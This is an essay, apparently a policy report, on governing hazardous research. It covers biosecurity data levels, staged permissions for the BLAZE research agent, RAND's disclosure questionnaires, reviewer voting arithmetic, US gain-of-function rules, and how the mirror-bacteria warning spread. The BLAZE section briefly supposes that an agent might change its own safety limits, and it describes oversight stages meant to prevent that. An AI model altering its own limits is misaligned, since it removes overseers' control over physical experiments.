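Suppose there is a 10% chance that a subject is dangerous, and a test on a proxy detects 80% of dangerous subjects and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 2.4%. Now suppose that the proxy resembles the subject in only half of cases, and that the test always comes out clean in the other half. The test now catches only 40% of dangerous subjects, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 6.6%. In the one-review model with the original benefit and harm, a project that relied on this test would not be worth starting, even if studying the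 proxy did no harm.

Researchers should therefore write down why they expect a proxy to be informative. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for ideas that AI-assisted researchers borrow from another field, and this record suits proxies well. The record states the assumption from the original field, how it maps onto the new one, where the two differ, what evidence the new field requires, and what test would lead people to reject the transfer. Experts from both fields judge the result, and a majority vote among AI agents can't settle their disagreements. For a proxy, the entry on differences is probably the most important. For example, if the suspected danger comes from how the parts of a system interact, testing each part separately will miss it.

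### Grading data by hazard

Two proposals from 2026 formalize the idea of graded steps. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much the data could be expected to help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities if developers trained the model on it.

| Level | What it covers, in general terms |
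|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Data that reveal general patterns in a broad class of viruses |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, including their ability to reach new hosts |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect people dangerous |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms |

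Controls become stricter at higher levels. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, where approved researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY for patient records, but such environments are still unproven for large AI training runs. The restrictions would apply mainly to newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save lives.

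There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. Two biological AI models whose developers left out certain viral data did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses. Whether the five levels sort data correctly is still largely untested. The scheme assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make relevant predictions from simpler data alone. If models can learn enough from large quantities of data at the lower levels, strict controls at the top will achieve much less, and the scheme will need revision.

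### Grading what an AI system may do

Yao and colleagues' system, BLAZE, uses AI agents to help with research. They propose four stages for expanding what it is allowed to do, from digital work to physical experiments.

| Stage | What the system may do | What people control | When it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Review literature, write code, run simulations and help with drafting | Scope, resources, claims and release | Failed validation or a breach of its limits |
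| D1 | Check laboratory protocols without operating equipment | The protocol and any move towards physical work | An unresolved hazard or a plan that doesn't fit the equipment |
| D2 | Operate approved equipment within preset limits | Every run, and stopping and restarting | An anomaly, a breached limit or a missing confirmation |
| D3 | Adapt experiments within a low-risk range approved in advance | The range, exceptions, and stopping and restarting | A safety trigger, drift or unfamiliar conditions |

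Passing one stage doesn't entitle a team to start the next. Good results at D2 with one instrument or class of hazard don't justify moving to D3 with another, and D3 also requires an independent safety review. Having to make a new case each time removes, at least in principle, the momentum that Devaraj and colleagues worry about.

The treatment of silence at D2 is also sensible. If a person doesn't confirm a run, the system stops.

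Only D0 exists today, so nobody knows how well the later stages would work. Yao and colleagues say the limits for physical work would have to be outside the agent's control, since the agent might otherwise be able to change them. They want permissions and records even at D0, since digital work can be hazardous too.

### An analyst's five steps

Suppose an analyst at a health ministry has to advise whether laboratories may publish a new class of biological data openly or should release it only to approved researchers. The finding that would change the advice is the probability that open release leads to serious misuse which controlled access would have prevented. The analyst plans five steps, with a review after each:

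1. **Published history.** The analyst reads how earlier restrictions worked and how controlled access performs for health records. If the data turn out to be widely available already, the inquiry stops, because a restriction would achieve little.
2. **A black box.** The analyst assumes that the data could help someone do serious harm, without asking how, and estimates the size of the harm and the cost of controls to legitimate research.
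3. **Evidence about the whole class.** The analyst looks at published tests of whether data of this general kind improve AI models, including tests on harmless proxies. Specialists give a range for the probability of misuse but leave out any technical reasons that aren't already public.
4. **One narrow question.** A specialist with authorised access answers a single question in private with "yes", "no" or "unsure".
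5. **Restricted specifics.** A cleared reviewer examines the data in a secure environment and reports only the conclusion.

Suppose controlled access imposes a burden of 1 unit and the misuse would do 500 units of harm. Restricting the data is then worthwhile if the probability of preventable misuse is above 0.2%. If the specialists in the third step put it between 1% and 5%, the expected harm of open release is between 5 and 25 units, at least five times the burden of controls. The last two steps might narrow that range but are very unlikely to change the advice, so the analyst can stop there. The advice would be the same even if the specialists' lowest estimate were three times too high. If they had put the whole range below 0.2%, the analyst could also stop, and recommend open release.

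The inquiry can often end here because the ministry is choosing a rule for a whole class of data, and a rough range is enough when the potential losses on each side are so different. The analyst should continue only if the range includes the threshold. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.55%. Open release would then do 1.5 units of harm on average, while restricting the data would lose 1 unit, so restriction is the better choice on current evidence. If the analyst could learn which probability was right, the ministry would publish in the first case and restrict in the second, for an average loss of 0.625 units. Perfect information would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.375 units, and the fourth step is worth taking only if the effort and risk it adds come to less than that.

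If the ministry restricts the data, someone will still have to decide exactly which files the rule covers. That person may need to see the restricted details, but a few people who already have access can do this work, so the analyst never needs to see those details.

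## Reviewing the work after each step

Each of the analyst's five steps ends with a review, so the ministry has to settle what the reviewers will ask, who they will be and what they can decide. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has published a procedure that covers all three. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe its two questionnaires, scoring system and set of possible decisions. To write the questions, they searched the literature, consulted RAND specialists, and tested drafts in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects. They designed the procedure for information hazards and warn that a laboratory would need to adapt it. They don't report how many hazards it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

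### Two questionnaires, each completed twice

The principal investigator, who leads the project, completes Part I while drafting the proposal. It has 10 questions and typically takes less than 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. An investigator who answers "no" can skip the follow-up questions. One who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, the harm it could do, who might exploit it and how severe the harm could be. The investigator then proposes ways to reduce the risk and explains how the team plans to share its results.

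In the rest of Part I, the investigator considers whether the information could help people counter the harm it might cause, and what unrelated benefits the world would lose if the team dropped the project or kept the results secret. RAND's leaders read the answers alongside the proposal and decide whether the project can go ahead and on what conditions. They can stop work on a proposal they would otherwise have approved and funded.

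Every approved project then goes through Part II, which has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team must complete it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than the project's midpoint, so a ten-week project has five weeks. By then the investigator should know more about which hazards may arise, but most of the research still lies ahead. Six questions revisit the hazards in more detail, and four cover how likely they are. The last six are about defences, such as export controls and the ability to prevent misuse, detect it early and trace it to whoever was responsible. Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer to the defence questions, since few investigators are experts on defences, and expect the leaders to look at those questions more closely.

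When the work is finished but not yet published, the team completes both parts again. The leaders compare the new answers with the old ones and look for hazards that nobody foresaw. Atanda and colleagues expect this to take most teams much less time, because they can copy their earlier answers. But copied answers will match the old ones even if something has changed. It would be safer for the team to list its unexpected findings before rereading its earlier answers.

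### From answers to a decision

In Part II the team scores the likelihood questions from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). The scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the words American intelligence analysts use for different probabilities. The directive has seven ranges, and Atanda and colleagues merged the lowest two and the highest two to make five. The team also uses the last four questions to score impact from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). These are among the questions the team may answer with "I don't know", so the impact score, which is half of the result, can depend on what the team knows least about.

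The team averages each set of scores, then uses downloadable forms to convert the averages into "anchored" scores. The paper doesn't define anchoring, but presumably it means matching an average such as 2.75 to one of the five points on the scale. The team uses the two anchored scores to find a box in a risk matrix, a five-by-five grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each box belongs to one of four risk groups, each with a recommended decision.

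| Risk group | Recommended decision |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2. A team might get these averages from scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 on the four likelihood questions and 1, 2, 2 and 3 on the four impact questions. A likelihood of 3 is the middle of the scale, roughly an even chance, and an impact of 2 is one point above negligible. The study falls in the intermediate group, so the team can continue the research but should leave the methodology and any sensitive datasets out of its publications. The leaders don't have to follow the grid. They also weigh the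 benefits and the investigator's written answers, and may consult outside experts before deciding.

Averaging can hide the score that matters most. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2, the same as four scores of 2. If the four questions describe different ways to misuse the findings, the easiest way should largely determine the overall score, and the 5 means that way is almost certain to succeed. If they describe events that must all happen before any harm is done, the least likely event matters most and the average is too high. Reviewers should therefore read the separate scores as well as the average.

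Three of the four recommendations let the research continue and differ only in what the team may share. This makes sense if the danger comes from publication. But a team in the high group may go on to learn even more dangerous things, which its members can't unlearn. RAND's leaders can pause or halt a project at any stage, but the grid has no box for that. Adding a recommendation to take only the next step and then return for another review would help with stepwise engagement.

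### What a single box can hide

Atanda and colleagues caution against relying too much on the grid. They cite *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), in which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids only crudely approximate expected harm. The problem is worst for small probabilities, because a single box can hold both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. If the event would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. For unlikely but severe events, Atanda and colleagues recommend especially careful judgement, which may include calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other rare disasters.

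The range is wider than their example suggests. In the intelligence directive, "very unlikely" extends up to 20%, and Atanda and colleagues merged that range into the lowest score, so a likelihood score of 1 can mean anything from almost zero to 20%. In the one-review model, different likelihoods within that range can support going ahead at once, going in steps or not starting.

Atanda and colleagues worry that unimportant threats may end up in the intermediate group because their impact score is so high. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A 15% chance of catastrophe would get the same two scores as a 0.01% chance, and the same advice to proceed and publish without the methods.

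Reviewers can avoid much of this by writing a range of probabilities and a rough size of harm next to each score. A note such as "between 0.1% and 2%, perhaps thousands of deaths" is still a guess, but another reviewer can dispute it, and anyone can multiply the numbers. The grid is still useful for sorting many projects quickly, as long as someone does this multiplication for the few that could end in disaster.

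### When to call an extra review

RAND's procedure requires reviews at three fixed points rather than after every step: at the proposal, in the early weeks of the project and at the end. In a two-year project, the second review takes place by week 8 and the third after week 104. That leaves 96 weeks without a scheduled review, during which the team does most of its work and probably learns most of what it will learn. The leaders can intervene during that time, but only if someone tells them there is a reason to.

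The Netherlands Biosecurity Office has a simpler tool that is tied more closely to events. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free online list of 15 questions about the organism under study, the knowledge and technology the research may produce, and the consequences of misuse. The researcher answers each with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A single "yes" or "unknown" is reason enough to consult the institution's adviser on biological risks, who can refer a difficult case to a committee. It is sensible to include "unknown", because a researcher who can't tell whether something is dangerous needs advice at least as much as one who can. The website stores the answers only on the researcher's computer, so the office doesn't accumulate a list of worrying projects.

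Vennis and colleagues advise researchers to complete the Quickscan when they plan new research, when they make important changes to a project, when they get unforeseen results, and before they publish. The first and last of these correspond to RAND's first and third reviews. RAND's procedure has no fixed review for the other two, which can happen at any time. Vennis and colleagues also want researchers to repeat the questions periodically, at intervals the institution sets, because the answers describe only the situation at the time. They point out that authorities have often assessed worrying research only when it was about to be published.

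Funders can require a review after an unexpected finding. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, is for funders choosing between research proposals. Among other checks, the funder finds out whether the researcher has a stopping rule, which is a plan to pause work and notify the funder if the research produces an unexpected finding with serious consequences. A researcher without such a plan has to write one before starting.

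A team working in steps should hold a review after each one, and call another in the middle of a step if any of these things happens:

- A result surprises the team or meets the stopping rule.
- An answer from the last review changes from "no" to "yes" or "unknown".
- The team wants to change its aim, method or materials in a way that the last review didn't cover.
- Somebody else publishes a finding that supplies a missing piece.
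- Someone outside the approved group is about to see the results.

The fourth trigger goes beyond RAND's and the Quickscan's triggers, which depend on the project's own progress. A paper from another laboratory can suddenly make a harmless, half-finished project dangerous, so someone on the team should be responsible for following the literature.

Extra reviews can be short, because the investigator can report what has changed since the last one and answer only the questions this affects. RAND's forms take a team less than three hours over the whole project. A half-hour review every month would add about six hours a year, plus the reviewers' own time, which is not much for most projects. A greater danger is that monthly reviews become a routine nobody takes seriously. If the reviewers have approved twenty uneventful steps, it may help to bring in someone new for the next review.

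### Who should review

The investigator knows the most about the findings and usually has the most to gain from continuing. A good review needs that knowledge, but the investigator shouldn't have the final say.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a committee to decide when AI safety researchers may keep something secret. It has at least three members: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. But if the researchers claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, there must still be a named outside reviewer. For claims that will be used to justify releasing a system, Navaie wants a formal body with standing members and written minutes, like the boards that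 review medical research on human subjects.

For each restriction, the committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible this is and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether removing details or limiting access would reduce the risk.
4. How much the researchers will disclose.
5. A date or condition for looking at the decision again.

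Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. Once a restriction is in place, a public log records that the researchers have withheld something, its general type, when the committee will reconsider and who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to reconsider on time. A challenge leads to a second review by a committee in which at least half the members took no part in the first decision.

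RAND's arrangement is more private, with all decisions remaining internal to the Meselson Center. When a hazard seems especially new, severe or hard to judge, the leaders can convene what Atanda and colleagues call an independent review entity, a group of experts from inside and outside RAND. The group advises the leaders, who keep the authority to decide. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions keep internal logs and consider publishing statistics or anonymised summaries of their cases.

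| | Navaie's committee | RAND's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a justification | Keeping material secret | Starting the research and releasing the results |
| Outsiders | At least one, in every case that matters for safety | Only if the leaders call them in |
| Who decides | The committee | RAND's leaders |
| What the public learns | That a restriction exists, the kind of material, and the members' names | Possibly statistics or anonymised summaries |
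| Appeal | To a committee with at least half its members new | None described |

RAND's approach is faster and exposes fewer people to the hazard, but it lets an organisation with an interest in publishing decide whether its own work needs outside scrutiny. Navaie's approach makes it harder for a company to hide embarrassing results by calling them hazardous, but it isn't well suited to preventing the release of material that should be withheld. Readers can challenge a decision to withhold material, but they can't challenge a decision to release it until it is already out. Appeals also expose more people to the hazard. If the investigator stays on a three-person committee and the other two members are replaced each time, five people have seen the material after one appeal and seven after two. A public log that names the general kind of material withheld can itself be an attention hazard,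 so in some fields the entries would have to be very vague.

A team could combine the two by having an outside reviewer take part in every decision, as Navaie proposes, and keeping the log private but open to an auditor. Anyone on the team who thought a release was dangerous could appeal beforehand, and the material would be held until a second reviewer had looked at it. This would give up some of the public accountability that Navaie wants, but it would correct the more dangerous of the two errors.

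Funders and journals can also review the work. A funder that follows NTI's guidance first screens proposals quickly and lets low-risk ones through. It assesses the rest in detail, and funds work that could cause widespread harm only if the researcher can show, among other things, that no safer research would serve the same public health purpose. Refusing money is an effective way to stop a project, but funders have most of their power at the start. Journals review the work after the researchers have learned everything. In a National Academies publication, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale describes an expert committee that the American Society for Microbiology created to examine worrying papers before publication. The committee had asked authors for changes but had not rejected a paper over safety or security. Those changes may have been enough, but this record gives little evidence that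 the committee would reject a paper if it needed to.

### One mistaken person, or one mistaken veto

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why things can go wrong when there is no committee and everyone who knows about a hazard decides alone whether it is safe to share, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. Each person's judgement contains some error, and if any of them can act alone, the one who acts will usually be the one whose error is most optimistic. The larger the group, the larger that error is likely to be.

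The earlier example of twenty-five people illustrates the curse. If each is 5% likely to misjudge a hazard as safe, there is a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) that at least one of them does. If nobody may release the information until another of them has independently judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 36%, and if three must agree, to about 13%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity": giving weight to what others in the same position think instead of acting on one's own judgement alone. People who can talk safely should share their reasons. Otherwise, each should allow for the fact that whoever acts is probably too optimistic, or leave the decision to the group or an institution.

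A colleague's refusal is strong evidence of danger. Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a reviewer calls a dangerous finding safe 5% of the time and a harmless one dangerous 10% of the time. If one reviewer calls the finding safe, the chance of danger falls to 0.6%. If a second, independent reviewer then calls it dangerous, the chance rises to 5.5%. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 200, as in the one-review model, releasing the finding would be worthwhile after the first opinion but not after both. An investigator who has heard "no" from one expert and looks for another who will say "yes" should therefore still take the first answer into account.

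Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem of blocking safe work. Five independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 10% of safe projects will together stop about 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵). That may be acceptable when the danger is extreme and the benefits are small, but for most research it is a great loss.

Requiring two reviewers to object avoids most of both errors. The table uses the one-review model with its original numbers, but lets several reviewers judge the work independently, at a cost of 0.5 each. The last column is explained below.

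| Reviewers and rule | Dangerous work stopped | Safe work stopped | Value of the project | Value with a 5% risk of a leak from each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Two, and either can stop the work | 96% | 19% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Three, and two must object | 90% | 3% | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Four, and two must object | 97% | 5% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Five, and any one can stop the work | Over 99.9% | 41% | 1.8 | −3.2 |
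| Five, and two must object | 99% | 8% | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Five, and three must object | 94% | 1% | 4.3 | −0.7 |

Five reviewers who can each veto the work do worse here than a single reviewer, because they stop so much safe work. If two of the five must object to stop the work, the project is worth more than twice as much.

Each extra reviewer could also leak the hazard, carelessly or on purpose. In the last column, each reviewer has a 5% chance of leaking a real danger, and a leak does the full harm of 200. The danger has a 10% chance of being real, so each reviewer adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 200, or 1 unit. Two reviewers is then the best choice. With the other numbers unchanged, adding a second reviewer is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below about 9% per person, while going from two reviewers to four is worthwhile only if it is below about 1.2%.

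These figures overstate the benefit of large groups, since reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. For a serious hazard, two or three discreet people with different backgrounds will often be better than a large committee. They should write down their opinions before they talk, so that the most confident one doesn't decide for everyone.

A team can also limit exposure by sending only difficult cases to more people, as both RAND and the Quickscan do. But then a case gets further review only if the first person to look, usually the investigator, flags it. If investigators flag 70% of real dangers and the committee catches 95% of those it sees, the process catches 66.5%, barely above the 65% that made the project worth starting in the earlier example. The team can partly fix this by also sending the committee a random sample of the projects that investigators thought were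 safe. If the committee reviews one in five of these, the process catches about 72%.

### The rules in the United States

Researchers who receive US federal money can't decide all of this themselves, and their rules have changed twice. The May 2024 policy divided worrying research into work with certain listed organisms and toxins, and work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded research that the government considers dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026.

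In early October 2026 the new rules are only partly in operation. According to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, projects that scientists or officials have flagged as possible dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused. Counting from 20 July, the government has 90 days, until 18 October, to set up a single independent body to review such projects, and federal agencies have 120 days, until 17 November, to publish detailed guidance. The suspension ends only when both are in place, and officials will then process the flagged projects under the new policy. NIH already expects institutions to review the policy and comply with it.

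*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of American biology societies, describes how the new policy relies less on a limited list of pathogens and more on the possible consequences of the research. This closes a gap, because a dangerous result can come from an organism that nobody thought to list. Wain-Hobson's commentary for the campaign group Biosafety Now, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that the prohibition also covers making mirror organisms. But judging consequences is harder than checking a list, and two institutions may reach different conclusions about the same experiment.

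According to the US Government, the investigator, the institution and the federal agency must each review the research and attest that it isn't in a prohibited category before funding or work can proceed. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal summary, adds that institutions must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, including work that nobody suspects of being dangerous. Research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work can still receive funding, but only after a risk-benefit analysis, a plan to reduce the risks, and a review by the new independent body. This body is the most promising addition because it has no stake in the project. The three attestations are a weaker check than they seem if the institution and the agency mostly rely on what the investigator wrote.

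An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose funding, become ineligible for up to five years, and face legal action for making false claims to the government. These penalties give people a strong reason to read the rules carefully, but may also discourage them from reporting a surprising result that puts their own project in doubt. Atanda and colleagues describe a different approach, which Snyder and colleagues (2025) call a "just culture". An independent authority would have a range of penalties, but researchers could report incidents without punishment and get technical help. This seems better for reviews that depend on people admitting to surprises, provided that the authority still punishes those who hide them.

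NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invites opinions until 19 October on a draft that would replace guidelines dating back nearly 50 years. The draft would extend coverage from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards, and would strengthen the committees that review such work at each institution. NIH also wants to remove unnecessary bureaucracy for low-risk research.

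Much hazardous thinking falls outside these rules. They apply mainly to institutions that take federal money, though those institutions must also monitor some of their privately funded work. Purely computational research is mostly exempt. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous biological projects. Wain-Hobson adds that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. A privately funded team that does only computational work may therefore have no outside reviewer unless it finds one itself.

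## Storing the findings and widening the circle

While a team waits for its reviewer's answer, it already holds the results of the last step. Someone could leak or steal them whatever the reviewer decides. The harm would depend largely on what the team had written down and how many people had seen it.

### Records to keep while a decision is pending

The safest record contains little beyond what is needed to make the next decision. When the health ministry's analyst asks a specialist the one narrow question, the analyst should write down the answer, the date and the specialist's name. Adding the reasons for the answer would make the note much more dangerous without changing the advice.

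Writing down too little also creates risks. If the specialist retires and someone challenges the advice, the ministry may have to ask another person, who then learns about the hazard too. A team that loses an experiment's results may have to repeat the experiment. It therefore makes sense to keep one copy of any details that would be dangerous to produce again.

Those details belong in a different document from the conclusion, because more people need the conclusion. The conclusion also needs careful wording. A funder can act on "Don't fund this class of work without a biosecurity review." If the conclusion is instead "We stopped because the test worked," every reader learns that the thing is possible, which is an idea hazard even without the method.

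Few people should have access to the details, and only for as long as they need it. Suppose each person who can open a file has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it through theft or carelessness. If 20 people have access for three years, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. With five people, it is about 14%, and if the team closes their access after six months, it is about 2.5%. The five people will still remember what they read, so closing access protects only the file.

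Safety paperwork can become a hazard, since a folder of completed RAND questionnaires, for example, could list an institution's most worrying findings. An investigator can instead write a general description on the form and refer the reviewer to the restricted file. Investigators should also keep details out of search engines and chatbots. A conversation with a chatbot often reveals more than a search query, because the user explains the background and then asks increasingly narrow questions. The chatbot's operator may then have a record of the team's whole line of reasoning.

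Finally, the team should log who knows what. Each entry should give the person's name, the date, the document or conclusion they saw, and who approved their access, but none of the hazardous details. If another laboratory publishes a missing piece, the team can use the log to see whom to warn. An attacker could also use it to choose whom to bribe or hack, so only one or two people should be able to open it.

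### Why telling a trusted body is hard to undo

Briefing a ministry or a security agency is usually much safer than publishing, but the team still gives up some control over how far the information spreads. The official's assistants and eventual successor may see the document, and email backups may keep copies of it. The team can ask the recipient to delete the document but can't check that every copy is gone, and a public body may be legally required to keep records or release them on request. The recipient can also decide whom to tell next.

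Governments can also misuse what they learn. The Soviet Union and South Africa pursued biological weapons in secret despite an international ban, according to an article in the online magazine Think Global Health. A team should therefore send only the conclusion at first, and provide details only if the body explains why it needs them.

Keeping findings secret can also do harm. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who wrote a guide to information hazards in biology, recommend considering the risks of secrecy as well as those of sharing. One way to balance them is staged disclosure, in which a team tells a small circle first and reviews each expansion of that circle before making it. Reviewers should ask what the next group could contribute, how little its members would need to know, and what would happen if one of them talked.

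### How the warning about mirror bacteria spread

The warning about mirror bacteria spread from a few people to the public in roughly this way. Ireland recalls in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that scientists writing in *Science* in 1992 had already warned that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and had urged anyone who wanted to make them to consider this first. James Smith, who helped write the later warning, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people had alluded to the risks over the decades but nobody had looked into them deeply.

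Synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards mirror cells around 2018, hoping among other things to produce drugs that the body wouldn't break down. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects to the US National Science Foundation. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria were a compelling candidate. According to Smith, no immunologists or ecologists attended. That year the foundation awarded a grant for work on mirror cells, which Ireland puts at $4 million and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* at $3 million.

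Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity. Ornes writes that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life. Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times that Esvelt had vaguely wondered about the danger before and later took his concerns to Open Philanthropy. In February 2022, Esvelt described these concerns to the microbiologist David Relman at a restaurant outside Washington. He hoped Relman would find a mistake, but Relman was troubled. It is unclear how much detail Esvelt gave him, or how many others knew by then.

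Open Philanthropy then brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists who could judge the danger. The group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that the danger wasn't real. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer. "And we failed." Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells.

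Each side had knowledge that the other lacked. The synthetic biologists knew how close the technology was, and the others knew what it might do outside the laboratory. Telling someone about a hazard is most dangerous when it gives them a new idea, but the synthetic biologists already had this one and were working on it. They were also best placed to stop. At this stage, the public didn't know that the inquiry existed or what it had concluded. It is unclear when these talks took place, whether the group told the public agencies that were paying for such work, and whether anyone set a condition for ending the talks.

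By mid-2024 a working group was forming under Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. Smith joined at about this time and helped recruit scientists from China, Japan, Europe and the United States. They met on video calls and argued over the wording of the article in a shared Google Doc. They intended to publish the article, so the main effect of a leak would have been to take away their control over the timing. It is unclear where they kept any details they left out. It is also unclear how many experts read the arguments and were not convinced, since anyone who disagreed would have had little reason to sign.

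The group took its warning to the public on 12 December 2024, when it published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in Science. The 38 signatories worked in nine countries, according to *Researchers call global discussion about possible risks mirror bacteria*, a press release from Glass's institute, JCVI. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, but they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

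The article is only a few pages long and refers readers to a technical report of about 300 pages for the evidence. The group published both at once, so separating the conclusion from the details made the warning easier to read but didn't restrict access to anything. Adamala and colleagues also had to name, in general terms, some components they wanted nobody to make, because scientists can't respect a limit that nobody has described. It is unclear whether they withheld anything from the long report.

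After publication, anyone could learn about the danger, but more people still had to be involved in deciding what to do about it. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) reports on a two-day meeting at the Institut Pasteur that June. The University of Manchester held another meeting, and in October Gillum and colleagues joined biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff at one in Washington. Astrobiology's *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) listed a Singapore event for 2025, but the conference there took place on 28 and 29 September 2026.

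These wider discussions exposed disagreements about science and policy. Ireland reports that early computer simulations supported the fear that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences was less certain. Scientists also disagree about how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. Some components might help make medicines but also bring a mirror cell closer, and Smith doubts anyone can know in advance how much closer.

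In 2026 more of the discussion moved to governments and international bodies. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum on governing them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* plans a report on where to put safeguards and who should act. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and a former head of the US drug regulator. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the signatories, provides the group's secretariat, so the group is probably not a fully independent check on the signatories' conclusions. Think Global Health described a separate study by the US National Academies as independent.

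The history resembles staged disclosure, since the circle grew in steps and each new group brought something the previous one lacked. But the accounts do not describe a formal review before each widening, and the group may have just invited people as it needed them. The reasoning is clearest for the decision to publish, which was the largest widening.

### Why the group published

The technical report opens with the group's case for releasing it. They admitted that publication would inevitably draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that drawing attention to a threat is not always best, but they gave two main reasons for publishing anyway.

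First, well-meaning scientists would probably have made mirror bacteria eventually. Many had this as a long-term aim, and several funders had supported them. Scientists who didn't know about the danger couldn't have avoided it, and might even have made the bacteria hardier for convenience in the lab.

Second, the technical barriers were still high. The group thought that succeeding within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists working for years on a large budget. Someone who wanted to cause harm could do little with the warning in the near term, but would find the task easier if reputable laboratories kept solving the hard problems. Scientists and regulators could keep the barriers high only if they knew which work to avoid. The barriers would also fall with time, so it was better to start early.

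Smith told 80,000 Hours that he found the argument about timing most compelling. Without a warning, people would either have made mirror life or noticed the danger later, with less time to deal with it. He also made, in effect, the option-value argument for a pause, which is that nobody can undo enabling work once others have learned from it.

The second reason depends on what people do after publication. Someone could read the report in 2040, when the work may be much easier, so publishing it in 2024 was a bet that safeguards would be in place by then. So far the results are mixed. Think Global Health reported in 2025 that, as far as the signatories knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders have said they won't support such research, and the US Government has barred federal funding for it. But The Straits Times noted in October 2026 that no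 binding global ban exists, that much privately funded work falls outside the funding rules, and that the enabling sciences have kept advancing.

### Hazards that are cheap to build

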